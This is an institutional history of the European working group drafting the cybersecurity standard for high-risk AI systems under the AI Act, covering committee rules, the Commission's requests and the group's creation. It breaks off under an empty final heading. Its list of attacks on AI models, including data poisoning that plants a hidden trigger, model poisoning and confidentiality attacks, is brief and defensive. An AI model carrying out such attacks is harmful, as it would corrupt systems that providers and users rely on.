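# Origins of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 5 on cybersecurity for AI and its link with JTC 13

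## The committees, the law and what a joint working group is

Working Group 5 (WG 5) is a group of experts drafting the European standard on cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. It belongs to JTC 21, the artificial intelligence committee run jointly by two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The group's title is "Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems". Its standard is numbered prEN 18282, and "prEN" marks a draft European Standard. If the European Commission accepts the finished text, companies that follow it will be able to show more easily that they meet the cybersecurity requirement of the EU's AI Act.

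The plan in 2023 was that JTC 21 would share the group with JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity and data protection, and with ETSI, the standards organisation for telecommunications. It is not obvious why one requirement of the AI Act needed its own group, why JTC 21 wanted partners for it, or how much of the partnership came about. The answers depend a good deal on what "joint" can mean under the organisations' rules.

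### The standards organisations and their committees

CEN covers most fields of standardisation, CENELEC covers electrotechnology and ETSI covers telecommunications. In its regulation on standardisation, the European Union (2012) describes CEN and CENELEC as based on "national representation" and ETSI on "direct participation". A software company that wants to influence a CEN standard goes through its own country's standards body, but it can join ETSI directly. The voting tables in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the common rulebook of the two organisations, list members from 34 countries, including a few outside the EU, such as Türkiye, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

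CEN and CENELEC work through technical committees, whose members are the national bodies. Where a subject concerns both organisations, they can set up a joint technical committee (JTC), which CEN describes as a way to avoid duplicate work. Their Technical Boards, which manage the programme of standards, must both agree to it, and at least five countries must commit to taking part. According to CEN's guidance on the development process, each country sends one delegation and has one vote, and a simple majority decides. JTC 21 and JTC 13 are both joint committees in this sense. The "joint" in their names refers to CEN and CENELEC, not to any link between the two committees.

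A committee leaves the drafting to working groups. CEN describes a working group as a set of experts who act in a personal capacity and report to a parent body. CEN-CENELEC still expects them to know their countries' positions, to lower the risk that members later reject the draft. National members and organisations with observer status in the parent committee can appoint experts. The parent committee appoints a convenor for up to six years. The convenor calls the meetings and is responsible for how the work is conducted.

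Those positions come from national mirror committees, groups that a national standards body convenes to follow the work of a European committee. Once a committee has agreed on a draft, the national members comment and vote on it in a 12-week Enquiry, and normally vote again in an eight-week Formal Vote. CEN asks members to consult every mirror committee involved and to settle on one position each time. If CEN leads the project, approval requires at least 55 percent of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries voting. For standards the Commission has requested, CEN also counts the votes of members from the European Economic Area separately. If the two counts give different results, the separate count decides unless the Technical Board finds a consensus.

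JTC 21 dates from June 2021, according to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into AI standards. CEN-CENELEC traces the committee to recommendations in its own response to the Commission's White Paper on AI, the road map of its Focus Group on AI, and the German Standardization Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence. The Danish standards body runs the secretariat. JTC 21 adopts international standards where suitable ones exist and writes European ones where EU law or the European market needs something different. It has also been responsible from the start for guiding other technical committees concerned with AI.

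JTC 13 covers cybersecurity and data protection. A standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems falls within the scope of both JTC 13 and JTC 21, so someone had to decide which committee would write it.

### What Article 15(5) requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main technical requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are parts, typically safety components, of products that EU law already requires a third party to check. Others, such as certain biometric systems, are high-risk because their use is listed in an annex to the Act. The provider, usually the developer who puts the system on the market, must make sure it complies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

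Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, separates accidents from attacks. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting a system's vulnerabilities. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar technical distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial reasons for unintended changes in a model's output. The cause can lie in the model, its input or its training data. For example, fog in front of a camera and a sticker on a road sign may lead to the same mistake, but paragraph 5 covers only the sticker.

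The paragraph names five things that a provider must guard against where appropriate:

- Data poisoning is the manipulation of the training data, so that the model learns something false or picks up a hidden trigger.
- Model poisoning is the manipulation of a pre-trained component, which then carries the attacker's changes into every system that developers build on it.
- Adversarial examples, or model evasion, are inputs that someone has designed to make a finished model err.
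- Confidentiality attacks draw protected information out of a system, such as personal data from the training set or the inner parameters of the model.
- Model flaws are weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker can exploit, though the paragraph offers no definition of the term.

The provider needs measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" all of these attacks. The measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a medical device and a recruitment tool will need different defences.

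The list in Article 15(5) covers only "AI specific vulnerabilities", but the general duty in the same paragraph extends to any vulnerability that an outsider could use to alter the system. For example, someone who breaks into an unpatched server and swaps the model file has altered the system's outputs without any knowledge of machine learning. A standard that covers Article 15(5) in full therefore has to deal with conventional cybersecurity as well, if only by referring to existing standards, and JTC 13 is the natural source of expertise for that part.

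### Presumption of conformity and the routes to it

Article 15(5) sets a goal and leaves the technical detail open. The EU has legislated for products this way since 1985, when, according to the European Commission, the "New Approach" limited product legislation to essential requirements and left the rest to harmonised standards. The Commission asks one or more of the standards organisations to write a standard, as it did for AI in 2023 and again in 2025, then checks the result against the law and its own request. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider who follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who does not follow it has to show by other means that the system complies. When the Commission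 replied to the Ombudsman, after September 2025, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal.

There are two other routes for cybersecurity. Article 42(2) of the AI Act gives the presumption to a high-risk system that has a certificate or statement of conformity under a scheme of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, once the scheme's reference is published in the Official Journal. The second route is through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. In 2026 the European Union decided to repeat this rule in the AI Act to make the connection easier to see, without changing how the two laws interact.

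Both routes help only to the extent that the certificate or declaration covers what Article 15 requires. A manufacturer whose declaration deals thoroughly with passwords and software updates, but not with poisoned training data, still has to deal with the poisoning. The two laws therefore leave a need for an AI-specific standard but make it awkward to write one in isolation, because providers may use it alongside standards for the Cyber Resilience Act and would rather not meet the same requirement twice in different words.

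Article 41 also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any for the time being, and that it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by delayed standards.

### What the rules provide for a shared group

The CEN-CENELEC rules do not define a working group that two committees share. The edition in force when JTC 21 planned WG 5 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023) includes "JWG", for joint working group, in its list of abbreviations, but its clauses on working groups, joint technical work and liaison contain no rule for such a group between committees. CEN-CENELEC deleted the abbreviation in the 2026 edition. Both editions mention one joint working group, on "Rules and Processes", but it is an administrative group under the presidents of the three standards organisations and does not draft standards.

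Under the ordinary rules, a technical committee or subcommittee sets up a working group, which reports to it. A standard in preparation, or work item, belongs to a committee's work programme, and for a joint technical committee both Technical Boards have to approve it. The rules do not provide for a work item with two owning committees. If WG 5 is a group of JTC 21, it can be inferred that JTC 21 owns the draft, decides when it is ready for Enquiry and is responsible for what happens to the comments, and that JTC 13 would have no vote on it as a committee.

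The national bodies behind JTC 13 would have a vote, because both committees draw their members from the same pool. A national body that consults all the mirror committees involved will ask its cybersecurity experts as well as its AI experts before it votes. It can also appoint to WG 5 an expert who already works on JTC 13's standards. Under the formal rules, JTC 21 could therefore have had JTC 13's expertise without calling the group joint. The label could add an understanding between the committees, for instance about a shared call for experts or about which subjects each would leave to the other. That may matter a lot in practice, but it depends on goodwill and would not appear in the formal rules.

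Liaison is a weaker link than shared drafting because each committee still writes its own standards with its own experts. Committees in related fields "shall establish and maintain liaison", which includes exchanging basic documents such as proposals for new work and working drafts. Their secretariats are responsible for maintaining it. A committee may also invite observers from another committee to its meetings. Since JTC 21 and JTC 13 would have had to maintain liaison anyway, a plan for a joint group must have aimed at something more. CEN and CENELEC can also create a coordination group for a topic that involves several committees, but such a group advises on the division of work and does not draft standards.

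Work with ETSI follows a different and much more explicit set of rules. CEN's *Joint work with ETSI* page refers to five modes of cooperation, which the three organisations have laid down in an agreement. In the 2023 edition they gave the organisation that does not lead the work the following rights:

| Mode | Arrangement | Speak in debate | Contribute to the draft | Approve the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
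| 1. Informative | One organisation does the work and keeps the others informed | No | No | No |
| 2. Contributive | One leads, others send written contributions | No | Yes, through a nominated observer | No |
| 3. Sub-contracting | One is in charge and hands a part to another | No | Only the sub-contracted part | No |
| 4. Collaborative | One leads, others send observers to the working sessions | Yes | Yes | No |
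| 5. Integrated | The organisations set up a joint technical body | Yes | Yes | Yes, by joint decision |

Mode 5 is a large step up from mode 4. In mode 4, ETSI's representatives can attend meetings, join the discussion and submit text, but they cannot hold the chair or the secretariat, and ETSI does not vote on the outcome. In mode 5, as CEN-CENELEC described it in 2023, the presidents of the three organisations decide together to create a joint technical body, and the organisations' boards ratify the decision. ETSI's members and the national delegations then take part alongside each other. Each organisation votes separately on the draft, which passes only if all three approve it, and they jointly own the published standard.

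A working group inside JTC 21 does not seem to be a body of that kind. In the 2026 rules, the term "technical body" covers committees, subcommittees and a few other units, but not working groups. For WG 5 to be fully joint with ETSI, the organisations would probably have had to create a new committee-level body. A JTC 21 group that admits ETSI delegates is closer to mode 4.

Evidence of what JTC 21 did comes from the Commission's standardisation requests, statements made by officers and agencies at the time, and the public registers and draft standard. The committee's minutes would be better evidence, but CEN-CENELEC rules say that working documents should not be shared outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of another JTC 21 group, WG 2. The department concerned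 replied that it does not receive them directly. The Commission later defended the secrecy, arguing that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law and that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

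## What the Commission's requests of 2023 and 2025 asked for

CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in response to the Commission's standardisation request, so the request is the first place to look for the origins of WG 5. The Commission could have used it to ask the AI and cybersecurity committees to share a group. It rewrote the request several times between 2022 and 2025, changing both the organisations responsible for the work and the wording on cybersecurity.

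### The drafts of 2022 and the removal of ETSI

The Commission issued a first draft of the request on 20 May 2022, according to *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*, a CEN and CENELEC notice about comments from the European Trade Union Confederation. The AI Act was still a proposal, but the Commission wanted standards available by the time the law applied, which it then expected in late 2024 or early 2025. CEN and CENELEC set up an ad hoc group to prepare for the request.

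At this stage ETSI was one of the intended recipients. Table.Media's *AI* (2022), a news report of 31 May, lists it with CEN and CENELEC as an organisation that was to develop the standards. Lindsay Frost, who chaired ETSI's coordination group on AI, told ETSI's members the same the next day. In *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Frost (2022) wrote that all three organisations had told the Commission the work fell within their competence, and that ETSI's technical committees would do its share. Comments were due by 30 June, after which the Commission would formally send the request to the three organisations for their agreement. In October a diagram by Patrick Bezombes, vice-chair of JTC 21, still showed ETSI next to CEN and CENELEC under the standardisation request (Bezombes 2022, *European standardization in support of the European Artificial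 Intelligence regulation*). The diagram may only show who writes European standards in general, so it is weak evidence of what the Commission intended that autumn.

The next draft came on 5 December 2022, with feedback due by 3 January. The cover sheet of the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) still refers to the standards organisations as a whole, but the decision itself is addressed only to CEN and CENELEC. The recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU decision, no longer mention that ETSI had also declared that the work was within its competence.

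The draft gives no reason for the change, but several outside accounts do. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, the Commission had criticised ETSI for letting non-European players influence it and for being slow to review its governance, and therefore addressed the request only to CEN and CENELEC. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, similarly understood the Commission's concerns to be about voting rights in ETSI and national standards bodies' control over requested work. The political scientists Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), conclude that the Commission "deliberately demoted ETSI", citing a press report from December 2022. They also quote the Commission's February 2022 standardisation strategy, which criticised decision-making in ETSI in particular for giving "an uneven voting power to certain corporate interests".

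These accounts agree with one another, and the concern arises because companies are members of ETSI in their own right. However, the Commission's published criticism was about ETSI in general, and only the outside accounts tie it to the AI request. Governance is the likely reason, but the Commission did not give it in the draft.

Bitkom thought the problem would soon disappear because the EU was amending its standardisation regulation so that only representatives of national standards bodies would take decisions on standards the Commission had requested. The EU adopted the amendment on 14 December 2022, nine days after the draft. Bitkom proposed that the Commission give ETSI the request on condition that ETSI change its procedures in time. It also warned that leaving ETSI out would exclude the telecommunications industry, which would face extra costs if it had to do its standardisation work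 elsewhere. ETSI later limited participation in developing harmonised standards to national standards bodies, as Hennessy and Mügge note, but the Commission did not add ETSI to the request in 2023 or 2025.

In the same draft, the European Commission wrote that ETSI "possesses specific expertise on certain matters, such as security", and told CEN and CENELEC to consult it. The criticism was therefore not about ETSI's technical ability. The Commission left CEN and CENELEC solely responsible for a cybersecurity standard but expected them to draw on expertise from outside their committees.

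### Cybersecurity as one of ten areas

The request covers ten areas, which stayed the same from the December 2022 draft onwards:

1. Risk management
2. Governance and quality of datasets
3. Record keeping through logging
4. Transparency and information for users
5. Human oversight
6. Accuracy
7. Robustness
8. Cybersecurity
9. Quality management for providers, including monitoring after a system is on the market
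10. Conformity assessment

Area 9 was the first to produce a harmonised standard referenced in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The requests list accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas, although Article 15 of the AI Act covers all three. CEN and CENELEC therefore had to produce something specifically on cybersecurity, and a few paragraphs in a robustness standard would hardly have been enough. This partly explains why JTC 21 has a cybersecurity project, but not why the project has its own working group. Hennessy and Mügge count five working groups in JTC 21 for ten areas, so most groups must handle more than one area or the committee must divide the work in some other way. Area 8 (cybersecurity) could have gone to a group also working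 on accuracy or robustness.

### The request of May 2023

The Commission adopted M/593 on 22 May 2023. Its English, French and German texts are all authentic, and the German one is titled *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023). The decision kept CEN and CENELEC as the only addressees and gave them until 30 April 2025, three months longer than the draft had.

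In M/593, the Commission asked for European standards "in support of Union policy on artificial intelligence". It did not ask for harmonised standards, because there was not yet a law for them to support. The Commission had planned from the start to request European standards first and turn to harmonised standards later. Frost told ETSI's members in June 2022 that the work could later contribute to harmonised standards, and the draft of December 2022 provided for an amendment once the Act was final. CEN and CENELEC began writing standards based on a proposal that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating.

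Under Article 10(3) of the EU's regulation on standardisation, a request takes effect only if the organisations accept it, and CEN and CENELEC accepted. They then had to submit a draft work programme within four months of notification, so the deadline fell in late September 2023 at the earliest. The programme had to list the standards, the technical bodies responsible for each, and the timetable. It also had to set out how CEN and CENELEC would involve small companies and civil society, respect fundamental rights and data protection law, and take account of ETSI's work where appropriate.

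### The replacement of 2025

In September 2024, after the AI Act had entered into force, CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" in the standards to the Commission. In January 2025 the Commission circulated its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025). The Commission attributed the delay partly to standards organisations not having previously written detailed test methods for high-risk AI systems, in particular for risks to fundamental rights.

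The January text would have amended M/593 by changing individual dates and phrases and replacing the annex with the technical requirements, but M/593 would have stayed in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613, instead repeals M/593 in Article 4. The Commission explained that the changes were extensive and that a new decision would be clearer.

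M/613 legally replaced M/593, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) call it the amendment of M/593, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *M/613*, lists it as "Amd 1 to M/593". "Amendment" is a reasonable description of the content, because the ten areas are the same and the Commission asked for the new standards "in continuation of the work started" under M/593. The catalogue entry also names ETSI as a recipient, although the decision is addressed only to CEN and CENELEC.

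If CEN or CENELEC refused the new request, the old one would continue to apply. The article refers to a decision C(2019) 4281 "in its version of 22 May 2023", apparently by mistake, since 22 May 2023 is the date of M/593, whose number is C(2023)3215.

The dates changed as follows:

| Version | Standards due | Request expires | Progress reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of 5 December 2022 | 31 January 2025 | 30 November 2025 | Every six months |
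| M/593, 22 May 2023 | 30 April 2025 | 28 February 2026 | Every six months |
| Draft of 14 January 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 28 February 2027 | Every three months |
| M/613, 23 June 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 28 February 2027 | Every three months |

The deadline in M/613 was barely realistic when the Commission adopted the request in June. CEN and CENELEC had less than ten weeks to finish all the standards, and their updated work programme was due two months after notification, only about a week before the standards themselves. If the three-month reporting period ran from adoption, the first regular report would have come after the deadline. The date had been more realistic in January, when it was over seven months away, but the Commission did not move it when adoption was delayed. M/613 allowed more time between the deadline and expiry, 18 months compared with ten under M/593. CEN and CENELEC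 were still adopting measures to speed up the work in October 2025.

M/613 also updated the request to match the final Act. CEN and CENELEC now had to produce harmonised standards, which can give a presumption of conformity. Each standard needs an annex, known as Annex Z, that links its clauses to the legal requirements they cover and lists any relevant requirements they leave out. M/613 also replaced the general descriptions that the Commission had written while the law was a proposal with references to the articles of the final Act.

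The conditions for using international standards also became stricter. In December 2022 the Commission expected that CEN and CENELEC could adopt some ISO and IEC standards, provided they adapted them to EU law. M/593 allowed cooperation with ISO and IEC as long as the results were fully consistent with European values and particularities. Under M/613, a harmonised standard should be based on an ISO or IEC standard only if that standard is compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act, including its definitions and objectives.

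Members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that the concept of risk in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, was unsuitable for the Act because it concerns risks to an organisation's operations, whereas the Act concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The same problem could arise in area 8, where a standard that protects a company's own information may not protect the people its AI system makes decisions about.

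The 2025 texts came too late to explain why WG 5 exists. CEN and CENELEC had planned the group in 2023, before the January 2025 draft, and it already existed when the Commission adopted M/613. The texts can explain what WG 5 later had to write, but the reasons for creating it must lie in the earlier requests or elsewhere.

### How the cybersecurity clause changed

The requirements for area 8 are in section 2.8 of Annex II. In the December 2022 draft the European Commission described the threats itself. The standard was to provide organisational and technical solutions that make AI systems resilient against malicious third parties who exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, these had to include measures against two kinds of attack:

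- Some attacks manipulate assets specific to AI. The draft's examples are data poisoning and adversarial attacks.
- Other attacks exploit vulnerabilities in the system's digital assets or in "the underlying ICT infrastructure", meaning the computers, networks and software on which the system runs.

The second item is conventional cybersecurity. Specialists in machine learning may know little about access control on servers or how a company should handle reports of software vulnerabilities, so a committee that followed this draft literally would have had good reason to look for help.

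In 2025 the Commission dropped the description. Section 2.8 of M/613 requires specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(5)" of the Act, and the January draft has nearly the same wording. The request therefore covers model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, which the final Act lists but the 2022 draft did not name. A standard that handles data poisoning well but ignores confidentiality attacks would not meet the request.

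The reference to ICT infrastructure disappeared with the rest of the description, but conventional cybersecurity remained part of the task because the general duty in Article 15(5) covers it. Both versions of section 2.8 also link the task to ordinary product security by requiring CEN and CENELEC to take "due account" of the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which was a proposal in 2022 and an adopted regulation by 2025. That wording does not oblige them to repeat the requirements or to cover all of them.

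M/613 shifts the emphasis somewhat, since its general requirements state that the standards shall "primarily focus" on the specific hazards and risks of high-risk AI systems. But the 2025 texts limit how far WG 5 can concentrate on attacks against models and leave everything else to existing standards. A clause that only refers the reader to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements that the other standard addresses. For example, if WG 5 dealt with server security only by citing a JTC 13 standard, the clause could not claim to cover that part of Article 15(5), and a provider would need to look elsewhere for a presumption of conformity on it. This rule, which was not in the December 2022 draft, makes cybersecurity experts more useful inside the drafting group than outside it writing standards for the group to cite.

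### What CEN and CENELEC owed ETSI

The December 2022 draft required CEN and CENELEC to consult ETSI while preparing their work programme and to try to agree on how ETSI would contribute. The consultation was to cover the cybersecurity standards in area 8, security aspects of the standards in the other nine areas, and any specifications for particular sectors or uses of AI. The work programme had to describe ETSI's contribution or, if the organisations could not agree on one, give the reasons.

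This would have put some pressure on CEN and CENELEC, which could not have left ETSI out without explaining why to the Commission. But the draft also stated that ETSI's contributions would not affect CEN and CENELEC's responsibility for carrying out the request. That is hard to reconcile with a fully joint body under mode 5, because ETSI could then have blocked a standard for which only CEN and CENELEC answered to the Commission. Mode 4, in which ETSI contributes but does not vote, fits the draft better.

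The articles of M/593 no longer include the duties to consult ETSI on the work programme and to explain a failure to agree. The European Commission repeated that ETSI had done relevant work and had expertise in subjects such as security, but it required CEN and CENELEC only to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, plan for this in their work programme and report on it. This is also a weaker requirement than working together, since a drafting group can read ETSI's published specifications without meeting anyone from ETSI.

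The annex of M/613 also requires CEN and CENELEC to take account of ETSI's work on the same three subjects and on testing and validation procedures for high-risk AI systems. To this end, they "shall endeavour to establish appropriate modes of cooperation with ETSI". The phrase recalls the five modes in the organisations' own agreement, but the Commission did not choose one, and "endeavour" means that CEN and CENELEC are obliged only to try. Sharing a working group would be one way to comply, and exchanging written contributions could be another.

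ETSI prepared for a larger role than these clauses guaranteed. In October 2023 it announced that it had turned its group on AI security into a full technical committee, partly to contribute directly to the Commission's requests (ETSI, 2023). Hennessy and Mügge counted 56 ETSI standards on AI, published or in development, in November 2025, most of them on telecommunications, networks and cybersecurity. They knew of none that was due to become a harmonised standard under the AI request.

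### The choice of committees

Neither JTC 13 nor JTC 21 appears in the December 2022 draft, the recitals and articles of M/593, the January 2025 draft or M/613. The Commission dealt with CEN and CENELEC as organisations and let them decide which of their committees would do the work.

The requests therefore explain why CEN and CENELEC had to produce a cybersecurity standard for AI and take ETSI into account. They don't explain the choice of JTC 13 as a partner, although parts of them may have influenced it. Standards in the ten areas were to use common terms and reflect how the requirements depend on one another, which was a reason to keep cybersecurity in the same committee as the rest. The infrastructure clause and the link to the Cyber Resilience Act were reasons to involve a specialist security committee. A group within JTC 21 with partners from JTC 13 would have met both needs, but so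 would an ordinary JTC 21 group with a few security experts. Under M/593, the choice belonged in the work programme, where CEN and CENELEC had to name the technical bodies responsible for each standard.

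## What officers and agencies said when the group was formed

M/593 left the choice of committees to CEN and CENELEC, so the reasons for a joint group have to come from the people who planned it. The most important of them is Patrick Bezombes, vice-chair of JTC 21. He raised cybersecurity before the committee existed, co-wrote a report on it for the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, and announced the plan for a joint group in May 2023.

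### An open question in 2021 and 2022

On 8 February 2021 Bezombes, co-chair of the CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on AI, spoke at a cybersecurity conference of ENISA and the European standards organisations. A permanent committee was about to replace the Focus Group. *AI and Cybersecurity* (Bezombes, 2021) lists six subjects for that committee, with a question mark after only one, "Securing AI and data (?)". Bezombes didn't explain the question mark, but JTC 13 and ETSI were already working on security, so he may have doubted whether the subject would belong to the new committee.

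Bezombes saw a strong need for cybersecurity specialists to counter threats to AI and its data. He ended by inviting ENISA, JTC 13, ETSI's cybersecurity committee and others to contribute to AI standardisation in CEN and CENELEC. The invitation, on a slide about Europe's digital sovereignty, did not mention a shared group, but it named both later partners more than two years before the plan.

JTC 21 initially planned a looser relationship with JTC 13. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), dated 16 March, lists JTC 13 among about twenty bodies to which the committee would offer guidance on AI, including those for railways, space and health informatics. The plan calls these relationships liaisons. It mentions security only as one of many market needs and engineering topics.

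According to Bezombes, JTC 21 had four working groups by October 2022, none of them for cybersecurity. He listed eleven standards that the committee was considering for harmonisation. The only security standard among them was ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management and is not specific to AI.

### ENISA's report of March 2023

A central question of the ENISA report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* was whether a standard like ISO/IEC 27001 would be enough. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) listed relevant standards, including drafts and planned ones. They compared these first with the three classic aims of information security, which are confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or the model) and availability, and then with the draft AI Act. They concentrated on machine learning and on ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose standards could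 become harmonised ones.

This document review did not test whether following a standard stops an attack. The content of many documents, especially drafts, was almost impossible to obtain, so those documents could be judged only by their titles.

They mainly argued that AI is essentially software, so what applies to software can apply to AI if someone explains how. Their example was data poisoning. Existing quality standards cover data manipulation, which includes poisoning, but a developer who looks up "poisoning" in such a standard will not find it. Guidance could explain the connection. On this view, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27002 and the quality management standard ISO 9001 can all reduce some of the risks to AI systems.

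The authors thought this approach had limits, however:

- ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 apply to organisations. A company can comply with both and still sell a vulnerable system, because the right defences depend on the system and its use.
- Developers combine data from many sources with other companies' components, and existing standards did not fully address how to trace them.
- A machine learning model always makes some mistakes. Without reliable metrics and test procedures, its user can't easily tell an ordinary mistake from the effect of an attack.
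- Defences against adversarial examples and data poisoning were still a subject of research, and results were often not comparable. For a system that keeps learning while in use, checking the new data in real time was especially difficult.

Filling the gaps requires people who understand machine learning, while security specialists work on the general standards. Bezombes and colleagues described a similar split between the two committees. JTC 13 dealt with cybersecurity in the narrow sense of protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. JTC 21 dealt with a broader sense that included trustworthiness, meaning qualities such as robustness, transparency and human oversight. None of the standards they listed for JTC 21 was specifically about the cybersecurity of AI.

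They also warned that it would be "inefficient and even counterproductive" for the AI and cybersecurity fields to produce separate sets of standards on the same characteristics. The two fields' roles had to be clarified. The fourth of their eight recommendations was to establish liaisons between AI and cybersecurity committees, so that AI standards would take security into account. ENISA's summary of the report, *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly called for "cooperation and coordination" between the committees. The report, which carried Bezombes's name, recommended only liaison, but two months later he announced the plan for a joint group.

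### The plan of 25 May 2023

Bezombes presented the plan in slides dated 25 May 2023, three days after the Commission adopted M/593. He announced a task group on the cybersecurity of AI, which was meant to lead to a joint working group with ETSI and JTC 13. The slides are the earliest known statement of the plan, and the only one from the time that gives specific reasons for it. They list four problems: overlapping laws, cybersecurity requirements spread across the whole request, overlapping management systems, and unclear roles in conformity assessment. The ENISA report covers all four and gives a good idea of what each involved.

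ENISA's concerns involved the AI Act, the Cybersecurity Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the last still a proposal. The Cybersecurity Act, for example, has three levels of assurance for certified products, and it was unclear whether or how they would apply to high-risk AI. A working group can't remove an overlap between laws, but it can word its requirements so that a manufacturer can use the same evidence for both. To do that, its drafters need to know what the other standards will require while those are still changing. On 7 June, less than two weeks after Bezombes's slides, JTC 13 set up its own group for the Cyber Resilience Act, as CEN-CENELEC JTC 13 (2024) reported at a later ENISA conference. Experts who sat in both groups would probably notice a conflict sooner than those who only exchanged drafts, but JTC 21 could have admitted such experts without sharing the group.

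Cybersecurity was area 8 of the request, but it also matters in most of the other nine. For example, the logs that a high-risk system must keep probably contain sensitive information and need protection, and human oversight can reveal attacks as well as ordinary faults. This is a reason for security experts to work with all of JTC 21's working groups, and a joint group that writes one standard on area 8 does only a small part of that. ENISA recommended liaison to address this problem.

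The third problem concerns management systems, the policies and procedures with which an organisation controls some aspect of its work. A company that develops AI might have separate systems for quality (ISO 9001), information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and AI (ISO/IEC 42001). JTC 13 was responsible for adopting the security standards in Europe, and JTC 21 was considering the AI standard. All three are international standards, so a European working group could not merge them. It could explain how to use them together, but the two committees could also have done that through liaison.

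The fourth problem is who checks AI systems and what they need to know. Bezombes and colleagues found no standard that adequately covered cybersecurity and described the competence of the bodies that audit, test and certify AI systems. ENISA was meanwhile studying whether the EU needed a cybersecurity certification scheme for AI. If that scheme and JTC 21's standard required different tests, a provider might have to pass both sets. Experts from both fields could agree on common tests in a joint group, but the law determines who may carry them out. ENISA would also have been an obvious partner here, but the plan named only ETSI and JTC 13.

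Considered separately, the four problems call for close coordination but do not strictly require a shared group. Bezombes may reasonably have thought that one group was simpler than four sets of liaison arrangements.

### ETSI's new committee

ETSI's specialists in AI security belonged to an industry specification group on Securing AI, which had been writing reports since 2019. ETSI's rules bar such groups from work covered by a Commission standardisation request, as ETSI explained on 17 October 2023 when it announced that the group would become a technical committee. The group therefore could not work under M/593 when Bezombes announced his plan in May.

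The new committee first met on 4 December and elected Scott Cadzow, one of Bezombes's two co-authors on the ENISA report, as its chair. According to ETSI (2023), it adopted eleven work items, including a specification for securing the computing platforms that AI runs on. Bezombes and Cadzow, who had written about the division of labour in March, were now leading the work on both sides of it.

According to ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023*, the group had been considering how to contribute to future harmonised standards, together with ETSI's cybersecurity committee and AI coordination group. Neither the announcements nor the report mentions a joint group with JTC 21. The change removed only ETSI's obstacle, since M/593 was still addressed to CEN and CENELEC alone.

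### When JTC 21 created WG 5

The January 2024 issue of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) describes WG 5 as "created in November 2023 from former TG in WG1". "TG" stands for task group, and WG 1 is JTC 21's strategic advisory group, which Bezombes convened. The former TG was evidently the task group he had announced in May.

The newsletter notes that it is not an official record. But members of another task group in WG 1 wrote it within about two months of the event, so they were well placed to know. It also mentions a webinar on 6 December 2023 at which a consumer organisation presented JTC 21's five working groups, so WG 5 must already have existed by then.

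The exact day in November 2023 is less certain, but JTC 21 probably set up the group at its eighth plenary meeting, held online on 6 and 7 November. A plenary is the natural occasion for a committee to set up a working group. The European Trade Union Confederation, which took part, reported the meeting in its December newsletter (ETUC, 2023) but did not mention such a decision, and the committee's own record of it is not public.

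The group was slow to start. In March 2024 the newsletter still called it newly created, and on 2 May two consultants at the Danish standards body, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, marked it "NEW" on an organisation chart. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) names convenors for the other four groups but none for WG 5.

### How the partners described the cooperation in 2024

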